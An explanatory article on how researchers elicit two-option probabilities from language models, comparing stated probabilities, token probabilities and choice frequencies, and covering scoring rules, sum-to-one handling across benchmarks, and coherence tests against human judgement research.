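# Two-line probability formats for measuring the judgements of language models

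## What is a two-line probability format, and what does it record?

In a two-line probability format, researchers instruct a language model to answer a question that has two options by writing one line per option, each with a label and a number between 0 and 1. The two numbers are meant to sum to one. Researchers often use a forced choice instead, which requires the model to pick one of the listed options. Where a forced choice would return "Yes", the two-line format might return 0.30 for "No" and 0.70 for "Yes". Researchers have used this format and similar ones for medical diagnosis, contested factual questions, text labelling and simulated shopping.

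### A documented prompt

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, print a clear example in their appendix. Their study compares the probabilities that models report with the diagnoses the same models give. The prompt begins with a patient, for instance a male inpatient aged 50 to 69 whose heart trace shows a particular abnormality, and a question about the probability that he has moderate or greater structural heart disease. The remaining sentences fix the shape of the answer. The model must answer in exactly two lines, one for each label, with "no extra text". A line consists of a label, a colon and a number between 0 and 1, and the labels are "No" and "Yes", in that order. A sample answer closes the prompt:

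```
No: 0.50
Yes: 0.50
```

The prompt does not state the sum-to-one rule, which requires the probabilities of the listed options to add up to one. The sample answer implies it, and so does the word "probabilities", since the patient either has the disease or does not. But a reply of 0.40 for "No" and 0.70 for "Yes" would follow every written instruction. The tests in the paper would not detect this error, because they use only the "Yes" number, which Yamin and colleagues write as p(x), the reported probability that the condition is present given the evidence x. When a pair does sum to one, leaving out the "No" number loses no information, because it is just 1 − p(x).

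The ban on extra text has a larger effect on what the evaluator gets, because it removes reasons, caveats and any remark that the case gives too little information to decide. Yamin and colleagues check for that last problem separately, by asking the model in a new conversation whether it can make a decision about the patient and which answer it would give if it had to. The probabilities imperfectly summarized what those decisions were based on, though the gaps were small for the strongest models.

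Other researchers state in the prompt that the two probabilities must sum to 1. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, studies how models weigh conflicting documents on questions such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. A prompt in the appendix includes this rule and requires exactly two lines, one for "Yes" and one for "No". However, the main text defines a model's belief as the normalised probability of the word "Yes" in the model's output layer, which is a different quantity from a number the model writes down. It is unclear which of the two was used for the results tables.

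A program can also enforce the rule that probabilities sum to one after the model has answered. In *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), models label texts by giving a probability for each category, and a validation step rejects any answer whose probabilities add up to a total more than a millionth away from one. The step does not repair rejected answers or automatically retry them. On a set of 3,581 sentences, it removed only two answers from Sonnet 5 and four from Qwen3-32B.

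The bare labels P(A) and P(B) are hard to find in published prompts. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) has the nearest match, a prompt that requests two final lines beginning "P(X=A | Z=E) =" and "P(X=B | Z=E) =". These are the probabilities that a variable X has the value A or B, given that another variable Z has the value E. The model calculates them from a table of counts in the prompt. E occurs 15 times with A and 9 times with B, so the correct answers are 15/24 = 0.625 and 9/24 = 0.375. The model may reason step by step first, and the prompt contains no rule that the probabilities must sum to one, since correct arithmetic ensures that they do. The two lines look much like those of the heart-disease prompt, but these can be checked against exact answers.

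Some formats drop the second line. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) has models judge a single statement and end with one line giving the word "Probability" and a percentage. For two exhaustive options, this records as much as two probabilities that sum to one.

### Tokens, temperature and three readouts

An evaluator could record things other than the number a model writes on a line, and these alternatives depend on how the model produces text. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words, parts of words, single characters or numbers. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then samples one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

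Temperature is a setting that controls how closely the draw follows the assigned probabilities. At temperature 1, the program draws in proportion to them. At any other temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one before drawing. Suppose the token "A" has probability 0.8 and "B" has 0.2, odds of 4 to 1. At temperature 0.5, the odds become 16 to 1, and "A" comes up about 94% of the time. At temperature 2, the odds shrink to 2 to 1. As the temperature approaches zero, the program comes to pick the most likely token every time.

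A readout is an evaluator's method of getting a judgement from a model. The two-line format yields a stated probability, which is one the model writes as text. The digits are sampled tokens, so the same prompt can produce 0.70 on one run and 0.60 on the next. Yamin and colleagues asked each question five times, and the answers to their standard prompt had an average standard deviation of about 0.10.

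A token probability is the probability the model's output layer assigns to a possible next piece of text, such as the letter A. To get it, the evaluator poses a forced choice with short labels and reads the probabilities before the program draws a token. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, numbered 1 and 2, and asked for the number of the morally worse one. They left out Anthropic's Claude because some companies, including Anthropic, do not give access to these probabilities. For the same reason, *System1-Arena* (2026) uses two methods in one benchmark. Closed models write out probabilities that must sum to 1, while for open models the evaluators read the probabilities of the label tokens.

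Choice frequency is the share of repeated runs in which the model picks a given option. Measuring it requires only the ability to ask the model the same question repeatedly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses it where only sampled choices are visible, counting how many of the valid A-or-B answers to a question were A. The estimate is subject to sampling noise. If a model picks A with probability 0.7, then 100 runs give an estimate with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 0.046, so a result of 0.62 or 0.78 would not be surprising.

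A token probability takes one more step before it resembles a two-line answer. The output layer spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, so the shares of the two labels normally sum to less than one. Evaluators therefore renormalise, which means dividing each number by the total so that the numbers sum to one. If q(A) and q(B) are the raw token probabilities of the two labels, then

P(A) = q(A) / (q(A) + q(B))

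and P(B) is the remainder. Wasson and colleagues normalise the probabilities of "1" and "2" against each other in this way. The formula works equally well on 0.60 and 0.40 as on 0.06 and 0.04, and returns 0.60 in both cases, although in the latter the model put 90% of its probability on something other than an answer. So it matters how much the labels held beforehand. In the moral-values study they held nearly everything: on average 0.9999 for GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek, 0.989 for Gemini and 0.984 for Llama 4. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, record the same total for each request alongside the renormalised figures.

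A token probability also depends on which option gets which label and on when the probability is read. *BayesBench* (2026) runs each two-option question twice with the labels swapped and averages the results. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and read the probabilities at the first token of the reply, whereas *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of honesty in moral dilemmas, reads the label probabilities either straight after the scenario or after the model has deliberated, in some runs for as many as 64 sentences.

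### One dilemma, read three ways

In an invented case, a bookkeeper at a small charity discovers that a colleague backdated a receipt to make a grant report balance. No money is missing. Option A is to tell the director. Option B is to raise it privately with the colleague and take no further action. The numbers that follow are also invented.

An evaluator using the two-line format gets 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B. That is the stated probability, and it takes one request.

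To get the token probability, the evaluator changes the prompt to "Answer A or B" and reads the probabilities at the output layer. A has 0.88, B has 0.10, and the remaining 0.02 is on tokens that might begin a refusal or "Neither". Renormalising over A and B gives 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90 for A.

To measure the choice frequency, the evaluator sends that same forced-choice prompt 100 times at temperature 1. The model answers A 86 times, answers B 12 times and declines to choose twice. A's share of the valid answers is 86 / 98, or about 0.88. At a temperature near zero, the same model would answer A on every run, and the share would be 1.00.

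The 0.90 and the 0.88 differ only by sampling error, because both describe the first token of the reply to one prompt. Wasson and colleagues note that, with their method, reading the distribution once gives the probability that repeated trials can only estimate. This equivalence fails if the model reasons before it answers, because each run may then reach the final letter through different reasoning. The stated 0.70 is the answer to a different question, so it need not match the other two figures, and its distance from the model's choices has to be measured.

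### Three things a pair can mean

Even with the readout settled, the same two lines, 0.7 and 0.3, can mean different things, depending only on how the question is worded.

The pair may express a belief about a fact, as in the heart-disease prompt. The patient either has the condition or does not, and a researcher can compare the number with medical records. On this reading, a model does well if about 70% of the patients to whom it gives a probability of 0.7 have the condition.

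The stated probability may instead forecast the model's own choice. In a prompt from *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), the model plays a shopper looking at brands of nappies and reports how likely it is to buy each, in percentages that sum to 100%. A forecast of 70% for one brand is right if the model picks that brand in about 70% of runs when asked to buy. The paper therefore treats the stated percentages as a counterpart to "revealed" probabilities, which it recovers from the tokens of an actual choice.

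The pair may instead give a degree of support for each option. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) has models rate their preference between two gambles on a scale from 0% (complete preference for Option B) to 100% (complete preference for Option A). A 70 on this scale means the model judges A to be better by some margin, and no outcome could show that 70 was too high. A model could give that answer and then choose A in every run without contradicting itself, just as a person may mildly prefer one restaurant and still go there every time.

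The bookkeeper's dilemma shows why the wording matters. "What is the probability that the director would learn of the receipt anyway?" asks for a belief about a fact. "How likely are you to choose each option?" asks for a forecast. "How strongly do the considerations favour each option?" asks for support. If the instruction is only to give probabilities for A and B, a reader cannot tell from the numbers which of these they represent. Chen and Li also say that evaluators in general need to map anything called a probability, whether read from tokens or written as text, explicitly to the event in question.

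### Why token probabilities are a poor guide to beliefs about facts

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) argues against treating the probabilities in a model's output layer as beliefs about the world, even though they record what the model was about to do before it wrote any number. The paper distinguishes distribution estimation, in which a model learns to reproduce how often things occur in its data, from response prediction, in which it returns one answer that should score as well as possible. The first phase of training, on large amounts of text, is distribution estimation. Later training on instructions and rewards pushes the model towards good responses, which changes what its token probabilities mean.

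Wagner and Abend give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If a model just continues a sentence about the toss, the probability it gives the word "heads" reflects how people write about coins, which may not match the coin's bias. Reporting habits also distort how models describe other things. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

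Now suppose we prompt the model to predict the toss. To be right as often as possible, it should answer "heads" every time, which is right in 70% of cases. If it answered "heads" only 70% of the time, it would be right in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The best predictor therefore gives "heads" a token probability close to 1, even though the chance of heads is 0.7. For the token probability to equal the chance of the event, the model would have to estimate that chance correctly and sample its answers in proportion to the estimate, and such sampling would make its predictions less accurate.

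Researchers often find that token probabilities exceed the rate at which answers are correct, and they usually describe this as overconfidence. Wagner and Abend call that description a category error because the two quantities "were never supposed to coincide".

Their remedy is to have the model state the probability in its output, which they call second-order prediction. The two-line format is one way to do this. Accuracy and honesty about chance then no longer conflict, because 0.7 is itself the accurate answer. They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated (they don't match how often the events happen), and that someone must check from outside whether the numbers obey the rules of probability. They attribute these problems to defects in the model's knowledge or reasoning, which better training can reduce, but attribute the mismatch in token probabilities to the objective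 itself.

Wagner and Abend acknowledge that published work commonly takes the opposing view, that token probabilities are reliable enough to use as estimates of how likely events are. Their argument does not rule this out in a particular case, but it removes the reason to expect token probabilities and event probabilities to agree. Experiments have to measure the size of any gap. The argument also does not show that a stated 0.7 reflects anything the model relies on elsewhere.

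The objection also doesn't apply to every use of token probabilities, because it concerns beliefs about facts. If an evaluator wants to know which option a model will pick in the bookkeeper's dilemma, the token probability measures that directly, at least when the model answers without reasoning. Inferring what the model prefers takes a further step, and Wasson and colleagues state explicitly that treating a first-token probability as a preference is an assumption.

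## Why do benchmarks ask for two numbers that sum to one?

With a fixed layout, a short program can collect the probabilities from thousands of replies by looking for a label, a colon and a number, so nobody has to read them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), in which models play Twenty Questions, uses a one-line version, "Yes: <prob1>, No: <prob2>", and forbids any extra text. Current models rarely break such layouts. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) asked chat models for answers in JSON, a standard text format with named fields, and its program could read all 18,192 replies. The stricter check in *Beyond Hard Labels*, which also tests the sum, excluded fewer than 1% of the items in each of its two other datasets (26 of 3,000 comments and 37 of 4,308 records).

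Convenience explains the fixed layout but not why evaluators want probabilities, since a program can read a single letter even more easily. It also doesn't explain the second number, which adds no information when the pair sums to one. The second number is useful mainly as a check, because it exposes faulty pairs such as 0.40 and 0.70. Asking for a probability for every option also lets evaluators use the same format for questions with three or more options, where one number isn't enough.

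### A graded answer from one request

A forced choice returns the same "A" whether the model slightly favours A or is nearly certain of it. A graded answer separates these cases, which can help evaluators judge which answers to trust more. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) used Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each listed option instead of writing text, to check whether documents supported claims. Of the claims that Jev called supported, 84.1% were. Among the most confident 35% of its answers, the figure was 97.1%.

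Evaluators can also get a graded result from forced choices by repeating the question, but this takes many runs. If the model picks A with probability p, the standard error of its choice frequency over n independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). To bring the standard error down to s, the evaluator therefore needs

n = p(1 − p) / s²

For p = 0.7 and s = 0.05, this gives 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² = 84 runs. A standard error of 0.02 would take 525 runs. Even with a standard error of 0.05, a benchmark with 1,000 questions would need 84,000 answers. Each answer would need its own request if the evaluator used Claude models through OpenAI's software, according to Anthropic's guide *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Newer Claude models also reject temperatures below 1, according to the guide, so an evaluator cannot measure the frequency at a lower temperature.

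A model can state a probability in one request, although the answer also varies between runs. Yamin and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 0.10, so the mean of four stated answers has a standard error of about 0.10/√4 = 0.05. Reaching the same precision with forced choices takes 84 requests.

Averaging a model's stated probabilities removes random variation but not a systematic gap between those probabilities and how often the model chooses each option. Suppose a model picks A in 70% of runs but states an average probability of 0.80. Averaging more stated answers will still give about 0.80, which is 0.10 too high as an estimate of the choice frequency. An estimate from 21 forced choices has a standard error of 0.10, the same size as that gap, and the error shrinks with more runs.

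A model's stated probability can differ from its choice frequency without any error by the model. With Wagner and Abend's biased coin, for example, the best predictor answers "heads" every time, although the chance of heads is 0.7. *Sample What You Say* (2026) explicitly trains models to make the two agree, by producing outcomes, such as heads or tails for a biased coin, in the proportions the models state. An evaluator who uses a stated probability in place of a choice frequency assumes that the two already agree.

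Models also make limited use of the intermediate probabilities that the format allows. The three commercial chat models that Zhuang and colleagues tested gave one option a probability of at least 0.99 in 63% to 93% of their replies. Those questions have computable answers, so near-certainty can be justified, but an evaluator learns little more from such replies than from a forced choice. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, used questions without certain answers, such as how likely it is that crops perished after a drought. The models they tested still rarely gave ratings near the middle of the 0-to-100 scale.

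### Interfaces that hide token probabilities

Token probabilities would also give a graded answer in one request, but evaluators often cannot get them. Kamath and colleagues give this as one reason for asking models to write a number. Their other reason is that a probability read before a model starts reasoning may not describe its final answer, which would be a problem even if evaluators could get token probabilities.

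By late 2026, the leading American companies had closed off most access to token probabilities for their strongest models. Interfaces usually return these probabilities as logarithms, called log-probabilities or "logprobs". OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove requests for them unless the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. *Jev-as-a-Judge* reports that a request for Astra's log-probabilities returned an error. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores such requests and always leaves the corresponding response field empty. On Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* why log-probabilities, which had worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash, no longer did. The reply was that they are "no longer returned for 3.X models"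 and that this is intended.

An evaluator who wants to compare the strongest models from all three companies therefore needs a different readout, though evaluators who run open models on their own machines can still read the output layer. So *From Prompts to Posteriors*, like *System1-Arena*, combines two readouts, using token probabilities for models that do not reason and written probabilities for models that do. When two models are measured with different readouts, the difference between their results may come partly from the readouts.

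Commercial interfaces that return token probabilities usually list only the most likely tokens, typically 20. This limit matters little for a yes-or-no question. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) simulated it on six combinations of model and dataset, and both verdict words were missing from the top 20 or 40 in at most 7 of 4,883 records. A greater drawback is that the probabilities tend to cluster near 0 and 1. Only two of the nine models in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) exposed log-probabilities, and between 65% and 94% of the resulting scores were above 0.99, so four decimal places were too few to tell many of them apart. Evaluators who lose access to token probabilities therefore do not always lose a finely graded measure.

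### Scoring a probability against an outcome

Evaluators can compare graded answers with the spread of human judgements, as Kamath and colleagues do, or score them against what happened. A common score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Evaluators average this score over cases, and a lower average is better.

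The Brier score gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate or hedge. Let q be the probability that the model really assigns to an event, and p the number it writes. By the model's own lights, the event happens with probability q, for a score of (1 − p)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − q, for a score of p². The score it should expect is

S(p) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

To find the p that makes this smallest, take the derivative with respect to p:

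S′(p) = −2q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)p = 2(p − q)

The derivative is negative when p < q, zero when p = q and positive when p > q, so the expected score is lowest at p = q. The expected score also equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for writing a number other than q. The second comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and nothing the model writes can reduce it.

Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to a patient having heart disease. If it writes 0.7, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it writes 1.0 instead, the expected score rises to 0.30. Writing 0.5 or 0.9, each 0.2 away from 0.7, gives 0.25.

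Squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome is essential. Suppose a model believes an event has a 0.7 probability. If evaluators scored the plain distance, writing 0.7 would give an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while writing 1.0 would give 0.30, which is better because lower scores are better. A model trained on that score would learn to write 1.0 for anything it thought more likely than not.

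The proof has limits even for factual questions. It identifies the best number to write for a model that is trying to minimise the score, but calculating the score afterwards doesn't make the model try to minimise it. A model that honestly reports a badly mistaken belief will also score badly. A forecaster that always writes 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. Jev did better, scoring 0.153 on the claims in *Jev-as-a-Judge*, so its probabilities carried information about which claims the documents supported.

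The argument also depends on an outcome, represented by the 1 and the 0 in the formula, that someone can establish independently of the model's answer. In the bookkeeper's dilemma, where the model divides its probability between telling the director and speaking privately to a colleague, no later event makes either option the true one. An evaluator could put a 1 beside the option that an ethics panel prefers, but the model would then minimise its expected score by reporting its probability that the panel prefers that option. If the evaluator used the model's own later choice as the outcome, the best number would be a forecast of that choice. The Brier score would not reward an accurate report of how strongly the considerations favour each option in either case. A benchmark of dilemmas without correct answers can still collect two numbers, but this proof is not a reason to believe them.

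### How *General Decision Models* collects its probabilities

Decision models such as Jev give evaluators another reason to ask for probabilities. These models normally output a probability for each option, so to compare chat models with them on anything beyond accuracy, an evaluator needs probabilities from the chat models too. *GLiDE* (2026), which describes how to build a decision model, lists the drawbacks of having a language model write its answer instead: each token requires another pass through the network, a program has to parse the text, and the text does not directly give the probabilities of the options.

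Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, make this comparison on JEVal, a benchmark of 11,257 questions from 36 existing datasets, in English and Chinese, on subjects including medicine, law and everyday reasoning. They define the task as producing a probability distribution over the allowed answers, with no negative values and a total of one. Decision models calculate this distribution internally, while chat models have to write it as JSON.

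A chat model first receives a message with the general rules. It must return one JSON object, with no explanation, and give every probability as a number between 0 and 1. The next message contains the question's background, the instruction and the options. A separate setting in the request specifies the answer's required fields. For a multiple-choice question, the model gives the label of its chosen option, a confidence, and a probability for every option, including any zeros. Some of these questions have only two options, such as two words that might complete a sentence, so the model gives two probabilities.

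For true-or-false questions, the model writes only the probability that the answer is "true", and the evaluators count 0.5 or more as "true". Leaving out the second number avoids pairs that don't sum to one, but it also removes a check on the model's answer.

The formal definition requires the probabilities to sum to one, but the prompt for chat models does not include this requirement, and Duan and colleagues neither reject nor rescale probabilities with the wrong total. Their checking program rejects broken JSON, missing or additional fields, unknown labels and numbers outside the range from 0 to 1, without repairing them. They resend unsuccessful requests and keep the first valid answer. They do not require the chosen option to have the highest probability, or the separate confidence to match that option's probability. An answer that chose A with a confidence of 0.9 and then gave A 0.40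 and B 0.70 would pass every check.

Keeping the raw numbers preserves evidence of such errors, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. Duan and colleagues use a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all the options. If the probabilities sum to one, the worst possible score is 2, which a model gets by putting all the probability on one wrong option. On one general-knowledge task, Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning scored 4.291, although it chose the correct option 77% of the time. Many of its answers must have had totals well above one, so the score partly reflects poor arithmetic as well as the quality of its forecasts. With reasoning switched on, the same model scored 0.099.

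### When the numbers do not sum to one

Other evaluators handle the same faults differently. Zhuang and colleagues tell chat models in the prompt that the numbers must add up to 1, then divide each number by the total in case they do not. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) test in *Jev-ToM* whether models can work out what people know, believe and feel. They treat a decision model's answer as wrong if its probabilities do not sum to one within a small tolerance. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tests medical diagnosis and rescales the probabilities that chat models write.

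| Benchmark | Probabilities with the wrong total | Unusable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Kept as written | Retried; final failures count as wrong but are left out of the Brier score |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Divided by the total | Count as wrong; every option gets an equal probability in confidence scores |
| Chung and colleagues | Count as wrong | Count as wrong |
| *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* | Rescaled | Up to three attempts |
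| *Beyond Hard Labels* | Excluded | Excluded, with no automatic retry |

Suppose a model gives A 0.40 and B 0.70, and B is correct. If the Brier score is computed by adding the squared errors for both options, the raw numbers score 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. Dividing both numbers by their sum, 1.10, gives about 0.36 and 0.64, which score 0.26. *Jev-ToM* would count the answer as an error, and *Beyond Hard Labels* would exclude it from the data.

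How often answers need rescaling depends on the model. In the rheumatology study, the researchers rescaled 164 of 210 answers from Qwen3-8B and 120 of 210 from Gemma 4 12B. For GPT-6 Sol, they rescaled four answers without reasoning and none at medium reasoning effort. Excluding these answers instead would have removed most of the data for the two small models and almost none for the large one.

A strict rule that the numbers must sum to one can also penalise rounding. Jev reports two decimal places, so three equally likely options come back as 0.33 each and sum to 0.99. In one experiment, Chung and colleagues paired every answer with every reason, which made the lists of options longer and let more rounding errors accumulate. Jev's results were invalid or failed 7.5% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the chat model GPT-5.6-Luna. But chat models only had to return the label of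 an option, so they could not fail a test of the sum. The problem almost disappears with two options, because rounding one number up normally rounds the other down by the same amount.

Rescaling can distort a reply that leaves out an option. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which has models simulate survey respondents, gives any missing option a probability of zero and then rescales the rest to sum to one. This would turn a reply containing only "A: 0.60" into a probability of 1 for A.

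Retrying affects refusals as well as formatting errors. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) repeats a request after an error, a refusal, or a truncated or malformed answer. Its main model needed retries on 4,114 of 345,500 requests, mostly because of rate limits and provider faults, so retrying can have changed the results only slightly. The same policy could matter more on moral dilemmas. If a model refuses three times and then writes 0.60 and 0.40, only the last answer appears in the results, and readers cannot see that the model usually declined to judge.

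*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) avoids part of this problem by recording refusals separately from probabilities that the program could not read. *When Synthetic Users Fail* also calculates its results both without the unusable answers and with each of them counted as a failed prediction, which shows how much those answers could matter.

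## What does the sum-to-one rule hide?

A pair that obeys the sum-to-one rule holds only one free number. Asking about each option separately gives two numbers that can vary independently.

Suppose an evaluator asks two models, in separate conversations, to rate options A and B from 0 to 1. Call the ratings a and b. The total, a + b, and A's share of it, a / (a + b), together carry the same information as the two ratings.

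| | Rating of A | Rating of B | Total | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.58 |
| Second model | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Renormalising keeps the share and discards the total. Both models then read 0.58 and 0.42.

If exactly one option must be true, as in the heart-disease question, the probabilities should sum to one, so totals of 1.20 and 0.60 are mistakes, which renormalising hides. But if the evaluator asks how acceptable each action is, the ratings need not sum to one, since two actions can both be fine or both be wrong. Renormalising these ratings removes part of the model's judgement.

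When a model forecasts its own behaviour, its probabilities for two actions that exclude each other can add up to less than one, but not more. In the bookkeeper's dilemma, the model cannot both tell the director and keep the matter between itself and the colleague, but it could do something else, such as write to the charity's auditor. Forecasts of 0.35 and 0.25 for the first two actions would be consistent, leaving 0.40 for all others, but forecasts of 0.70 and 0.50 would not, because they add up to 1.20.

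### Four reasons to write 0.5 and 0.5

An even split is the hardest pair to interpret. A model may write 0.50 for each of the bookkeeper's options because it rates them equally good (indifference), or because it lacks a fact that would settle the matter, such as whether the grant's rules require a report (ignorance). A model trained to stay out of such questions may write the most neutral pair the format allows (refusal). A model may also split evenly because it judges both options wrong, perhaps because the director ordered the backdating and the trustees should hear about it.

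Whoever uses the answer should respond differently depending on why the model favours neither option. An indifferent model can safely take either action, but one that lacks a fact should ask for it, and one that rejects both options should take neither.

Separate ratings can distinguish two good options, which might get 0.90 each, from two bad ones, which might get 0.05 each. But ratings of 0.50 and 0.50 could still mean either that the model lacks the information to judge the options or that it judges both to be mediocre.

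Dempster-Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability, represents ignorance directly by allowing some belief to stay uncommitted. It assigns belief to each option according to the evidence for it. With no evidence, A and B both get 0 and the whole 1 stays uncommitted. Strong but balanced evidence might give 0.45 to each and leave 0.10 uncommitted. *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory* treats these numbers as measures of justification, so more support for one possibility need not mean less for another.

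### Asking about a claim and its opposite

For questions of fact, evaluators can look for hidden errors by asking about a claim and its negation separately. The two probabilities should sum to one, which evaluators can check without knowing the correct answer. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' probabilities often broke such rules, in ways that resembled human errors.

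Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, measured how often a model's confidence in a claim and in its negation fails to add up to 100%. They had GPT-4o write claims without a settled answer, such as claims about the average IQ of left-handed people, and the negation of each, then corrected faulty items by hand. Seven models gave their confidence in each statement as a percentage, and the researchers averaged five answers per statement. Across the models, 72% of the pairs had totals more than 10 points away from 100. For GPT-4o, which was tested on 100 pairs, the figure was 59%. Telling the models to think step by step made almost no difference. An error of just over 5 points on each statement can put a pair over the 10-point threshold, but 46% of GPT-4o's pairs had totals more than 15 points away from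 100. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran a stricter test on newer systems. They used 160 items from two datasets. In one, a model judges whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other, it judges whether medical abstracts support a "yes", a "no" or no clear answer to a research question. The researchers asked in separate requests whether a given label was correct and whether it was not correct, which made 480 pairs of opposite questions. They compared Jev, the commercial decision model, with two readouts of the open model Qwen3.8-27B.

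| Readout | Average distance of the sum from one | "Yes" to both questions | "No" to both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 0.122 | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | 0.293 | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |

For every question, Qwen stated one probability for "yes" and one for "no", and the researchers renormalised them to sum to one. Even so, the sum of the "yes" probabilities for two opposite questions differed from one by 0.122 on average. A pair that sums to one shows only that the two numbers in that answer are consistent, so the model may still give a conflicting answer to the opposite question.

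With token probabilities, the totals were usually too low. When the label was "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first, Qwen gave an average of 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment". With stated probabilities, the totals were slightly too high on average, so part of the inconsistency comes from how the probabilities are read out.

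The sum-to-one rule can hide more when there are more options. When Li and colleagues asked Jev about the three labels one at a time, its probabilities summed to 1.14 on average. When they asked it to choose among all three, the probabilities always summed to one, so an evaluator who used only that format would miss the excess.

Some of this inconsistency may come from sensitivity to wording. "The label is not X" and "the label is either Y or Z" mean the same thing in this test, but Jev's answers to them differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as its negation error. Consistency alone also proves little, because a system that gave every label 1/3 and every negation 2/3, whatever the item, would pass all the checks.

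GPT-5 did far better in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026). The model judged the chances that Donald Trump and Joe Biden would each win particular states in the 2020 election, in 553 sessions matched to human participants by age, sex, education and home state. The sum of its two probabilities for the same state differed from one by 0.00004 on average, compared with 0.248 for the people. However, GPT-5 had access to its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came first, so its answer about the first candidate in a state was still available when it judged the second. The result shows that GPT-5 keeps its numbers consistent when it has access to them, which is an easier task than answering in separate requests, as Li and colleagues required.

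*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven of the strongest current models on a related rule, the law of total probability, under which an event's overall probability must equal the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. Two models' answers satisfied the rule to within about 2 percentage points on average, while three models had persistent errors that differences in question wording could not explain.

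### Two options in human judgement

Psychologists studied the same rule in people long before anyone applied it to language models. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has some amount of support from the evidence. If s(A) and s(B) are the supports for two competing hypotheses, the judged probability of A is

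P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The formula for renormalising implies that judgements of two complementary hypotheses sum to one, and experiments usually find totals close to one. With three or more hypotheses, people's separate judgements typically sum to more than one. Describing a hypothesis in more detail also raises its judged probability.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, explain these patterns by random error instead. In their model, a person estimates a probability by counting remembered cases, and misreads each one with a small probability d. If the error-free estimate is P, the average estimate becomes

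P + d − 2dP

The average estimate for the opposite event is found by replacing P with 1 − P. The two averages add up to 1 + 2d − 2d = 1 because their errors cancel. With d = 0.1, estimates that should be 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.82 and 0.18 on average, which sum to one although each is wrong by 0.08. With three exhaustive options, the errors no longer cancel, and the average total is 1 + d, or 1.10.

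This also helps explain how earlier research could find totals close to one while Imannezhad and colleagues report a large human error of 0.248. That figure is the average absolute distance from one, so totals of 0.75 and 1.25 each count as an error of 0.25 even though they average to one.

Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, argues that numerical estimates make people look more consistent than they are. In his first experiment, 440 students read about two finalists for a political award. Some read a version in which both finalists looked strong, and others read one in which both looked weak. Half the students gave percentages, and half chose among eleven phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", which Windschitl scored from 0 to 10. With phrases, the total for the two finalists rose from 10.3 in the weak version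 to 12.4 in the strong one. With percentages converted to the same scale, it rose from 9.9 to 10.5. The effect was smaller in a second story with two outcomes, where the results for phrases and percentages did not reliably differ.

Windschitl also cites an experiment by McKenzie in which people learned the symptoms of two invented diseases and then judged patients who had exactly one of the diseases. Among people who had learned about each disease separately, the probabilities they gave the two diseases tended to sum to more than one when the symptoms fitted both, and to less than one when they fitted neither. The first result matches the 0.70 and 0.50 in the example above, and the second matches the 0.35 and 0.25.

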